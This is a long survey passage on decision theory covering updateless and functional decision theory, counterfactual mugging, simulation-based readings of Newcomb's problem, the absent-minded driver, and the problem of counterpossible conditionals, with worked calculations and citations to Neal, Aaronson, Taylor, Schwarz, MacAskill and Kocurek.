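An agent that evaluates policies without using its latest observation has to evaluate them from some earlier state of knowledge. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raised this problem as a question about where the 0.5 in Nesov's calculation comes from. Nesov made the coin deterministic, so the 0.5 can't come simply from the coin being fair. Someone who knew enough physics could have worked out before the toss that it would land tails, and for that person the policy of paying was always worth −$100. The figure of $4,950 therefore depends on choosing a point of view from which the agent knows about the offer but not how the coin will land.

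Going further back causes a different problem, because the agent then doesn't know which predictor it will meet. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. Let *p* be the probability of meeting this second predictor instead of the first. The policies are then worth:

- Pay the first predictor if asked: (1 − *p*) × $4,950
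- Refuse: *p* × $10,000

Paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. Once the first predictor is in front of you, *p* is effectively zero, but an updateless agent isn't supposed to use that fact. Some readers thought this made the theory absurd, because the agent seemed to prefer old probabilities to better ones. Others replied that the agent should act as its past self would have wanted in that exact situation, and that its past self had no reason to think the second predictor more likely than one with the opposite rule. That reply works when the effects of imaginary predictors cancel out, but it makes the decision depend on probabilities for strange cases that nobody knows how to estimate.

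Dai's own starting point is very early, since the agent's source code fixes the list of programs and the utility function before any input arrives. Dai suggested that by default the list should cover every structure that exists mathematically. But he didn't specify the component called mathematical intuition, so he left open whether an agent should also disregard mathematical facts it has worked out.

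Suppose Nesov's predictor replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Before calculating the digit, the agent thinks odd and even are equally likely and would want to commit to paying. Afterwards it knows the digit is odd and the $10,000 was never possible. If it then refuses, its earlier and later judgments conflict in the way UDT was meant to prevent. If it pays, it has to evaluate its policy as though it didn't know the digit, and the same argument applies to everything else it has calculated. But it can't disregard all mathematics, because it needs some to work out which policy is best.

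Committing early also matters when agents can predict one another. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The human can't simulate the agent but knows that it can simulate people, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any larger number would earn it nothing. The better predictor gets only $1, and Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can hurt an agent. The agent might do better by settling on a policy of writing 5 before it simulates anyone, but if two agents both reason that way, each has an incentive to commit first and to think less beforehand.

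By 2023, Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought this line of work had shown decision theory to be more puzzling than people had realised, and he listed the race to commit early among the unsolved problems. He also pointed out that UDT assumes an agent whose preferences don't single out its own position in the world. But most people care especially about themselves, and someone who has just seen the coin land tails may care much less about the person who would have collected the $10,000.

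## When the predictor simulates the agent, the agent may be the simulation

Under timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, the agent counts consequences that its physical act doesn't cause. The agent may not need to do this when the predictor works by simulating it. In Yudkowsky's example, the predictor's copy of Andy faces the boxes at 7am and the original faces them at 8am. If the copy has experiences like Andy's, whoever is looking at the boxes can't tell which of the two he is. If he is the copy, his choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty, in the ordinary sense of "cause". Even a causal decision theorist could then have a reason to take only box B.

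### Why accurate prediction might need a copy

Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached this argument independently. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. On this definition, a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication.

He then argues that no cruder method could predict your choice reliably, because you could base it on anything in your memory. He imagines someone who remembers a patronising summer-camp counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts 27 letters in the names, and takes one box because 27 is odd. A predictor who could foresee that could foresee anything else about the person. Aaronson therefore calls the problem "you-complete", because computer scientists call a problem "complete" if solving it would solve every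 other problem in its class. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he writes that this is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

Neal adds that a stray memory or a broken pencil lead could change someone's decision, so a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain. David Lewis suggested such a method in 1979: predicting his own choice by putting a replica of himself in a replica of his predicament. Neal finds it strange that philosophers kept mentioning simulation without noticing that the person deciding might be the replica.

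Some of Aaronson's readers doubted that prediction needs a full copy. One argued that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes you take, and that this might depend on a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could make the choice depend on any part. But few people would base it on something as arbitrary as a count of letters, and the same reader thought of an easier method. If Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could find out who accepted it and predict that they would take one box. Those people would have no reason to think they were simulations, so by causal reasoning they should take both. An excellent record therefore doesn't establish that the predictor runs simulations, and the agent needs other evidence of how it makes its predictions.

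### Neal's calculation

Neal assumes that the agent does know the method. The predictor runs one simulation and fills box B only if the simulated person takes one box. The agent thinks it equally likely that she is the real person or the simulation, and in either case she wants the real person to receive as much money as possible. The real person's winnings are:

| | You are real, simulation takes one box | You are real, simulation takes both | You are simulated, real person takes one box | You are simulated, real person takes both |
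|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from taking one | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. Taking one box loses $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation, whatever the other version of you does. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is

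0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Let *R* be the probability that the simulation and the real person make the same choice. It doesn't appear in the causal calculation, but it does matter under EDT, where the two acts are worth:

- One box: $1,000,000 × *R* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *R*)/2
- Both boxes: $1,000 × *R* + $1,001,000 × (1 − *R*)/2

The difference is $999,000 × *R*. If *R* is 0.99, for example, one-boxing is better by $989,010.

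The two theories favour one-boxing by different amounts because a causal agent counts only what she herself brings about, while an evidential agent also counts what her choice indicates about the other version of her. Taking one box raises the probability that the other version does the same from 1 − *R* to *R*, an increase of 2*R* − 1. Averaged over the two positions, the other version's one-boxing is also worth $499,500. The evidential advantage is therefore

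$499,500 + (2*R* − 1) × $499,500 = $999,000 × *R*

If *R* is one half, your choice is no evidence about the other version's choice, and evidential and causal decision theory give the same figure. If *R* is 1, the evidential figure is twice the causal one, because there are two versions of you and each contributes $499,500.

TDT also gives an advantage of $999,000 when the simulation is perfect, but for a different reason. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that an agent who may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real choice, but never both. In TDT, the agent's computation determines both.

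The causal figure is the same at every value of *R* only if any errors come from the simulation choosing differently from the real person. Neal mentions that errors could also come from a careless assistant who sometimes fills the box wrongly after a perfect simulation. If the assistant does this with probability *e*, a simulated choice of one box raises the chance of a full box from *e* to 1 − *e*. CDT then favors one-boxing only when (1 − 2*e*) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, which requires the assistant to be right more than 50.05% of the time, the same threshold as EDT's in the ordinary problem.

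### Whether you could be the simulation

An agent can still take one box if she thinks she is less likely to be the simulation than the real person. If *s* is her probability of being the simulation, one-boxing is better under CDT when *s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000. This simplifies to *s* > 1/1,001, so two-boxing is better only if she is almost certain that she is real.

She might be certain that she isn't the simulation because she has experiences and thinks a simulation wouldn't. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. He accepts that someone who rejects this could regard the simulation as a "zombie", which behaves like a person but feels nothing. Neal thinks that person, knowing she isn't the simulation, should treat the predictor like one who uses statistical categories and take both boxes. But she would need to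 be very confident in her view of consciousness. If she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the simulation has experiences, her probability of being the simulation is about 0.5%, five times the minimum needed to justify one-boxing.

A predictor might also be able to learn what a simulation would do without creating a conscious copy of the agent. *Outside the Box*, an article from the physics research institute FQXi, describes a proposal for doing this with counterfactual quantum computation, which infers the result of a computation without performing it. An agent who knew that the predictor worked this way could be sure she was real, and the causal case for one-boxing would disappear even though the predictions were just as good.

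The simulation must also be unable to tell that it is a simulation. Perfect copying is impossible under current physics because nobody can duplicate a quantum state without disturbing the original. Neal thinks a coarser copy might be conscious and quite similar to the participant, but that some people's copies would often choose differently from them. A program on an ordinary digital computer would be easy to copy exactly, though Neal leaves open whether the right decision for such a program is the same as for a human.

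A two-boxer could object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, since the original agent knows that the predictor has already filled or emptied box B. Neal accepts that one could read the rules this way, but he thinks a nearly perfect predictor would then be impossible. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he had already used the same uncertainty to answer Nozick's story about a friend who can see into box B. If you are the simulation, the friend may not be there, but if he is there and understands the situation, he will advise you to take only box B.

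Finally, the simulated person has to care about someone else's money, since the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she chooses. If she cares only about herself, her choice makes no difference to her when she is simulated, so she should decide as though she were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Aaronson stipulates that the simulated person wants to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal suggested in 2006 that she might already have intended to give the money to charity, in which case it wouldn't matter which of them received it.

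By 2026 Neal doubted that a simulation could coherently lack this concern for the real participant. People change from minute to minute, he argues, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future self. This argument is weaker than the rest of his case, because a person expects to become her future self, while the simulation doesn't expect to become the real participant. But the simulation needs to care only a little. If she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, CDT recommends taking one box as long as the simulation values the real participant's dollar at more than a thousandth of her own.

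### When randomising helps

If the predictor runs one accurate simulation of you, you gain nothing by randomising. Aaronson supposes that you take only box B with probability *p*, so the predictor fills it with the same probability. Your expected winnings are $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), and they are highest when *p* is 1.

Neal shows that this changes if the predictor runs three simulations and follows the majority. Suppose that each of them, like the real person, takes one box with probability *p*, using separate random devices. The probability that at least two take one box is

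q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

and the real person's expected winnings are $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*). The best value of *p* is about 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. Expected winnings are then $1,000,000.08. A single simulation that takes both boxes does no harm, because the other two outvote it. The small chance of taking both boxes adds about 17 cents from box A and loses about 8 cents through the risk that two simulations do it together.

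An agent inside the problem can reach the same probability by causal reasoning. She gives a probability of 1/4 to being real and 3/4 to being one of the simulations. As a simulation, she affects the prediction only if the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The gain from taking one box is therefore

(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000

This is zero at the best value of *p*, so she has no reason to regret whatever her random device selects. Neal thinks the example refutes the idea that real and simulated people are one person who must always choose alike, since the benefit comes from their sometimes choosing differently.

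### The absent-minded driver

Causal reasoning from the inside agreed with the best plan here. Economists had already studied when the two agree, in a problem with no predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He should leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. He knows that when he reaches an exit, he won't be able to tell which it is or remember whether he has passed another.

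If he can't randomise, he can only exit at the first opportunity or never exit, so he plans to keep driving and get 1. But if he plans to continue with probability *p* at each exit, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the plan is then worth 4/3.

At an exit, he has to estimate which one he is at. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so over many trips 60% of his arrivals are at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein use this 60% as the probability that he is at the first exit. If he now chooses a new value of *p* for this exit and any later one, the best value is 1/3. They call this a paradox because his best choice has changed even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect and his preferences are the same.

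Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting involve different considerations but that no inconsistency arises. The conflict disappears if the driver treats only his present act as under his control and takes his behaviour at the other exit as given. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider this approach, which treats him at each exit as a separate decision-maker, and find that the optimal plan is then consistent. Suppose he expects to continue two-thirds of the time at the other exit. Continuing from the first exit is then worth (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 4 = 2, so his options are worth:

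- Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so he can follow his plan. This is ordinary causal reasoning combined with uncertainty about where he is.

### Which probabilities lead to the best policy

The same reasoning can support paying in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates you hearing that it landed tails. If you hear that it landed tails, you may be real and lose $100 by paying, or you may be the simulation whose answer decides whether the real you gets $10,000. If the two are equally likely, the expected causal gain from paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, the same as an updateless agent calculates before the toss.

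Equal odds are less obviously right when the number of simulations depends on chance. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin. On heads he fills box B at random, and on tails he simulates the agent and follows the simulation's choice, so he is right 75% of the time. This has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an experimenter wakes a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. "Halfers" think that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only a third of wakings follow heads. In Cooper and colleagues' case, a halfer would give a 1/4 chance to being the simulation, and a thirder would give 1/3.

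With the usual sums, a causal agent takes one box on either view. Suppose instead that box A holds a larger sum, *A*. A policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and one of two-boxing is worth $250,000 + *A*, so one-boxing is better if *A* is below $500,000. A causal agent who follows the thirders switches to two-boxing at $500,000. One who follows the halfers switches at about $333,333, so if *A* is $400,000 she takes both boxes, though one-boxing is the better policy.

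This doesn't show that thirders are right about probability, and many people find their view odd. Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which an experimenter makes a thousand copies of you if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If every room is white, thirding makes heads a thousand times as likely as tails. But keeping to even odds also has a strange result if, on heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. If the odds are even before you see your room's colour, finding that it is white should make you almost certain that the coin landed tails.

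Piccione and Rubinstein proved a general result that connects thirding with the best policy, and in 2016 Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, applied it to UDT. Taylor considered agents who respond only to what they currently observe, in problems where any predictor runs copies of them. In these problems, CDT with thirder probabilities endorses every policy that UDT selects.

Suppose the agent's policy changes slightly. The resulting change in the policy's value, as calculated at the start, is a sum over all the points at which the agent might act. Each point contributes the causal benefit of the change there, weighted by how many times the agent expects to be at that point. Thirder probabilities are proportional to these weights. So if a causal agent using these probabilities would expect to gain by acting differently, a small change of policy in that direction would have raised the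 policy's value at the start, and the original policy couldn't have been the best.

CDT with these probabilities can also endorse bad policies. If the driver instead gets 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, he should never exit. But if he expects always to exit, he concludes that he is at the first exit and that if he drove on, he would leave at the second and get nothing, so he exits. Neal's predictor with three simulations creates the same problem. An agent who expects every version of herself to take both boxes sees that her choice alone can't change the majority, so she takes both as well and receives $1,000. UDT avoids this problem by comparing whole policies.

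Cooper and colleagues give an example in which causal reasoning endorses the worst policy as well as the best. Two identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. On each occasion, she acts as though she had run three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority five times out of six, and otherwise done the opposite. There are six simulations in all, so Dorothea gives a probability of 1/7 to being herself. CDT then endorses three policies:

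| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The last is the best possible policy and the middle one is the worst.

Taylor's result also requires that the agent cannot tell herself apart from her copies. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each knows which one she is. Under causal reasoning, each should then defect, even if the colour has no effect on how either of them thinks. The result also does not cover agents that can simulate their predictor.

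Cooper and colleagues try to extend the approach to cases without literal copies. When the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, they can always find probabilities and assumptions about the effects of the agent's act that make CDT endorse the best policy. In another version of the twins' problem, Dorothea assigns a 5/6 probability to being Theodora, although nobody is simulating her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as she does, but Theodora's behaviour in this version only partly matches Dorothea's. It is hard to see why Dorothea should believe she is probably her sister, except that this belief leads to the right choice.

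Even this method fails for some problems in which a tiny change of policy causes a sudden jump in the prediction. Nozick's rule that box B stays empty for anyone who chooses at random creates such a jump, since the slightest chance of two-boxing would empty the box. For at least one problem with a jump, Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable assignment of these probabilities lets CDT endorse the best policy. They count an assignment as reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy of her that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

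Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2011 to do without these probabilities. In his anthropic decision theory, an agent uses the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, without asking which copy she is, and chooses as though she controlled every decision linked to her own. If the simulation is perfect, she takes one box for much the same reason as an agent using timeless decision theory.

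Armstrong's approach turns the Sleeping Beauty dispute into a question about goals. Suppose that each time the woman wakes, she can pay *x* for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants to maximise her total winnings, always buying is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × 2(1 − *x*), so she pays up to about $0.67 and bets like a thirder. If she cares about average winnings per waking, always buying is worth 0.5 × (−*x*) + 0.5 × (1 − *x*), so she pays up to $0.50 and bets like a halfer. Likewise, the simulation's concern for the real person becomes one of the agent's stated goals, but the agent still has to know which decisions are linked to its own.

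## Whether a fixed function could have returned a different answer

An agent that follows TDT or one of its successors asks what would happen if its decision function returned something else. But a mathematical function has exactly one output for each input. If the function returns "take one box" on certain inputs, it could not have returned "take both boxes" on those inputs, just as 6288 + 1048 could not have equaled anything but 7336. An agent that takes one box has therefore rejected the alternative by reasoning from a mathematically false premise, that its function returns "take both boxes".

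Philosophers call a conditional of this kind a counterpossible, because its "if" part could not have been true. Every decision under FDT involves at least one, since the agent compares several outputs and its function returns only one. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of these conditionals "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT at this time". Soares and Levinstein also admit that there is "no full theory of counterlogicals", another name for these conditionals.

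### Why every answer comes out true

On the standard theory of conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if *A* were the case, *C* would be" is true when *C* holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which *A* holds. If *A* is impossible, there are no such worlds. Lewis counted the conditional as true in that case, because no world in which *A* holds could be a counterexample. Both of these sentences are then true of an agent whose function returns "take one box":

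- If the function returned "take both boxes", box B would be empty.
- If the function returned "take both boxes", box B would contain $1,000,000.

This ruins the calculation of expected utility. Suppose the agent weights each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the function returned a given act, and is sure that the function returns "take one box". Every conditional about two-boxing then has probability 1, so the value of two-boxing is the sum of all the possible winnings. These are $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, which add up to $2,002,000, twice the most that anyone could win. One-boxing is worth only $990,000 with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, so two-boxing looks better, but only because the agent is sure it won't do it.

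Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), also concludes that anything would follow if a fixed function returned a different answer. He starts from how mathematicians use impossible suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, accept that whatever follows would be true, however absurd, and derive a contradiction. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose the function returns 1 for "take one box" and 2 for "take both boxes". If it in fact returns 1 and we suppose that it returns 2, then 1 = 2. Subtracting 1 from each side gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an empty box would contain a million dollars and, Schwarz adds, a round square.

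In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he expects that world to have radically different laws, or to be one where every mathematical statement is true. He imagines either world as having no atoms or electrons, and nothing of value. An agent would learn nothing about box B by comparing our world with that one. He concludes that without an account of what would follow if a mathematical truth were false, FDT is only a "promissory note".

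Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's output changed, and people already answer these fairly well. Yudkowsky and Soares liken the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to compare its options and then discards.

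The comparison with scratch paper helps answer MacAskill, since an agent can leave most of a world out of its notes, but the agent still has to decide which facts to change along with its output. The example of the mathematicians is less helpful. A mathematician who explores the negation of a conjecture follows its implications, and if she reaches a contradiction, she stops because she has proved the conjecture. An FDT agent has to evaluate the option it will reject without reaching such a contradiction.

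Yudkowsky and Soares would like to have an operator, written true(φ), that revises the agent's probabilities to represent a scenario in which the logical sentence φ holds. The agent would then choose the act *a* that maximises

E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

They don't know how to define this operator, so their official formula uses Pearl's "do" and a diagram that already shows what depends on the function's output.

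The agent can't avoid the problem by supposing only that it acts differently. In blackmail cases, an FDT agent refuses to pay because an agent that would refuse is less likely to receive a demand. Schwarz points out that this means judging the refusal by scenarios in which the agent never gets to refuse. Supposing that the agent refuses rules out those scenarios, since it is trivially true that if the agent refused, it would refuse. The agent must therefore suppose something about its function rather than its act.

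### Probabilities under an impossible supposition

Even if someone found a way to suppose a mathematical falsehood without making everything true, Schwarz doubts that the revised numbers would be probabilities. Let *h* be the false statement that the function returns "take both boxes", and let P* be the agent's probabilities after supposing *h*. His argument runs as follows:

1. The agent supposes *h*, so P*(*h*) = 1.
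2. The agent is still certain of elementary arithmetic. If it were no longer sure whether 0 = 1, it couldn't evaluate anything.
3. Arithmetic entails that the function returns "take one box", and so entails not-*h*.
4. A statement can't be less probable than something that entails it, so P*(not-*h*) = 1.
5. P*(*h*) and P*(not-*h*) now add up to 2, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

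Whether a fixed function could have returned a different answer matters for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem of James Joyce's applies to FDT as well as CDT. The theorem shows that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise a form of expected utility. Schwarz replies that Joyce assumes the agent's probabilities stay coherent under a supposition.

MacAskill repeats Schwarz's objection more briefly. He suggests that no such probability function can exist, because any probability function is certain of all logical facts and everything they entail. A commenter replied to his note that a method called logical induction relaxes this requirement by extending probability theory to cover logical uncertainty. But the commenter conceded that this method had so far produced only a conditional closer to EDT's, which gives FDT's answers in only some problems.

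Uncertainty about the output can't fully explain how FDT agents consider alternatives, because they don't stay uncertain. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent, Fiona, who works out that FDT agents take one box. She is then almost sure that her own function returns "take one box" and that the box is full. They insist that she still won't take both boxes, because she evaluates that option by imagining that her function returns something else. A theory of uncertainty about arithmetic can describe her reasoning before she knows the answer, but she still needs to consider the other output afterwards. An agent that can prove facts about its own output faces a related difficulty, the five-and-ten problem.

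Schwarz also worries about how much else to change when we suppose that FDT had returned a different output. We have some idea how to suppose that a particular event had gone differently, such as a match failing to light. But FDT's output is not an event at a particular time and place, since it concerns every agent who ever uses the function on those inputs. Suppose that FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. If we imagine that it recommended two-boxing instead, we have to decide whether it would still recommend paying the driver. If it wouldn't, an agent facing the boxes might choose one box because of what happens to people stranded in the desert.

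### Whatever algorithm I have

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Alexander Kocurek argues that most agents never need to suppose anything impossible. Kocurek is a causal decision theorist but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of discussion.

The argument relies on a familiar ambiguity. The number of planets in the solar system is eight. The number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been, because there might have been nine of them. Similarly, "my decision algorithm" can pick out a particular function or whatever function I happen to use. Let δ be the function that in fact represents how an agent decides. The agent can then suppose either of these:

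- δ returned "take both boxes".
- The algorithm I use, whichever it is, returned "take both boxes".

The first supposition is impossible if δ returns "take one box". The second is contingent, because the agent could have used a different algorithm. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings. Kocurek notes that Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein use the *de re* reading in their statements of FDT.

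The second reading still gives FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem. If the agent had used an algorithm that takes both boxes, a reliable predictor would probably have noticed and left box B empty. The agent would also smoke in the smoking lesion problem, since a different algorithm would not have removed the lesion. In Death in Damascus, the agent would stay in Damascus, since Death would have foreseen whatever the algorithm returned.

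The second reading also suits people better. Few people know which function describes their deliberation, so asking what a particular function would have returned is of little use to them. An agent who is uncertain which algorithm she uses should include that uncertainty in her calculation, and the second reading includes it.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a similar proposal. In their version, FDT′, the agent runs through a set of other functions, asks how well she would do with each, and copies the best one. They object that the predictor forecasts the output of her actual function, *d*. For the prediction to change, she would have to imagine everyone who predicts *d* acting as though *d* behaved like another function, which is also impossible.

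This objection fails when the predictor examined the agent herself. If she had used another function, he would have examined someone with that function, so nobody has to imagine *d* behaving differently. The objection has more force when two deciders have no common history. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species might independently develop and adopt the same decision theory, much as humans and aliens might independently discover arithmetic. If a human had used a different algorithm, the aliens would still have used theirs, so on Kocurek's second reading the human has no reason to expect their choice to change with hers. FDT links the two choices, but we can preserve that link only by supposing that the shared function itself returned a different answer.

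In the Alignment Forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes a way to imagine that *f* returned *b* when it really returns *a*. We find another function *f*′ that returns *b*, and put it in place of *f* in every process linked to the decision. Nothing impossible happens, because *f*′ really does return *b*. But we have to know which processes are linked before making the replacement, and Leong leaves open how *f*′ must resemble *f*.

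Leong also suggests that agents sometimes need to set aside part of what they know. Someone who sees a million dollars in a transparent box, and knows that the predictor is perfect, can infer that she will take only that box. If she ignores what she sees and what she will do, two consistent scenarios remain. In one, she sees a full box, takes it alone and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. She can then compare the two, though she has to accept that a scenario in which the box is empty is relevant to what she should do when it is full.

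### Agents who know their own code

Kocurek thinks the impossible supposition returns for an agent who is certain that she would use the same function whatever its output. Write δ̂ for "the algorithm I use, whichever it is", and P(X ‖ Y) for the probability of X on the supposition that Y. The assumption, which Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness, is

P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ̂ returns a) = P(δ̂ = δ ‖ δ returns a) = 1

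On this assumption, the agent's algorithm would still have been δ if it had returned "take both boxes". So she can't suppose that her algorithm returned a different answer without supposing that δ did. Given some modest further assumptions, the two readings then assign the same probabilities.

Kocurek suggests that a person might reach this state after years of therapy or a series of invasive brain scans, or by becoming convinced that she would follow a certain decision theory regardless of its outputs. The assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own source code. FDT's developers had such agents in mind and often write as though an agent knows it follows FDT.

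But knowing one's own code isn't enough to make the assumption true. Someone who knows she is wearing a red coat can still suppose she had worn a blue one, and an agent that has read its source code can suppose its programmers had written something else. Kocurek points out that the assumption conflicts with a principle the philosopher Daniel Nolan proposed in 1997, that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. An agent could have had a different algorithm, so we should imagine that before imagining that δ returned something it couldn't.

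Schwarz had already asked why FDT doesn't have the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A*", which is contingent. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they hold fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT. The case of the two species suggests a reason, since if we suppose only that she had been a different kind of agent, the aliens still do the same thing.

For agents who do need impossible suppositions, Kocurek answers Schwarz's argument about probability by distinguishing the logical words an agent uses in her own thinking from those a theorist uses to describe her. An intuitionist, for example, doesn't accept "*A* or not *A*" until someone has proved one or the other, so she may give that sentence a probability below 1. A theorist describing her beliefs can still use the ordinary "or" and "not", and by his standards the probability that *A* holds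 or doesn't hold is exactly 1.

Let ∧ and ¬ be the agent's own "and" and "not", and let ∩ and − be the theorist's. If the agent supposes a contradiction, *A* ∧ ¬*A*, her revised probabilities can be

P*(A ∧ ¬A) = 1 and P*(A ∩ −A) = 0

In Schwarz's argument, the agent may give probability 1 to both *h* and ¬*h*, her own negation of it, and so treat a contradiction as true in her own terms. The theorist's negation, −*h*, then has probability 0, so the probabilities of *h* and −*h* still sum to 1, as the axioms require. Arithmetic rules out *h* when the words have their usual meanings, but the supposition may change what the agent means by them.

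This keeps the probabilities coherent but doesn't show that Joyce's theorem applies to FDT. Schwarz thinks the theorem also requires that the supposition used to evaluate an act make that act certain. FDT violates this in blackmail cases, because if FDT recommended refusing, the agent probably wouldn't receive a demand to refuse.

### Three ways to make sense of the impossible

Coherence also doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should have, because nobody has a general method for finding out what depends on a function's output. Kocurek sorts the existing theories of counterpossibles into three groups, and each leaves a different part of this question open.

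Theories in the first group add impossible worlds to the possible ones. "If the function returned 'take both boxes', box B would be empty" is true if box B is empty in the nearest impossible world where the function returns that answer. The opposite conditional, that box B would contain a million, can then be false. The theorist still has to say which impossible worlds are nearest. FDT requires the nearest one to differ from ours only in one output of one function and in whatever follows from it in the agent's surroundings. MacAskill assumes that it would differ in all of mathematics and physics. Because impossible worlds need not be consistent, logic alone can't show which view is right.

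The second group uses diagrams like Pearl's, with nodes for mathematical facts as well as events. These theories are often called grounding accounts, because an arrow can show that one fact explains or "grounds" another without causing it. Yudkowsky's computation nodes are similar. An agent can intervene on one function's output without changing the rest of arithmetic, which avoids MacAskill's empty universe. This approach could also answer Schwarz's question about the hitchhiker, because FDT's outputs in the two problems can have separate nodes. But both answers depend on how someone draws the diagram. Drawing a single node for both outputs, or no arrow from the function to the prediction, would produce different recommendations from the same theory.

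According to theories in the third group, including Kocurek's own work with Ethan Jerzak, we suppose something impossible by reinterpreting the words so that the sentence is true. These theories don't use impossible worlds. Someone who says "if whales were fish, biology books would need rewriting" may be imagining a different use of "fish", not a whale with gills. An agent considers pairs of an interpretation and a possible world that make "my function returns 'take both boxes'" true, and checks whether they also make "box B is empty" true. Kocurek and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language of conditionals, this approach and the impossible-worlds approach lead to the same logic.

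Reinterpretation also plausibly explains how people know such conditionals, because they already know how to consider other uses of a word. But changing what "my function returns" means doesn't by itself change what is in the box. The agent must also choose a world to go with the new interpretation, and choosing one where the predictor left the box empty already assumes that the prediction depends on the function. Kocurek accepts that context limits which pairs of interpretation and world are reasonable and that the theory is incomplete, so "in a sense" the problem remains.

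Kocurek doubts that any single ordering of worlds, or any single diagram, works for every purpose. Artificial agents might instead learn which orderings or diagrams earn them the most utility in a range of typical situations. This could be a practical way to build an agent, but it wouldn't persuade a two-boxer, who already accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer.

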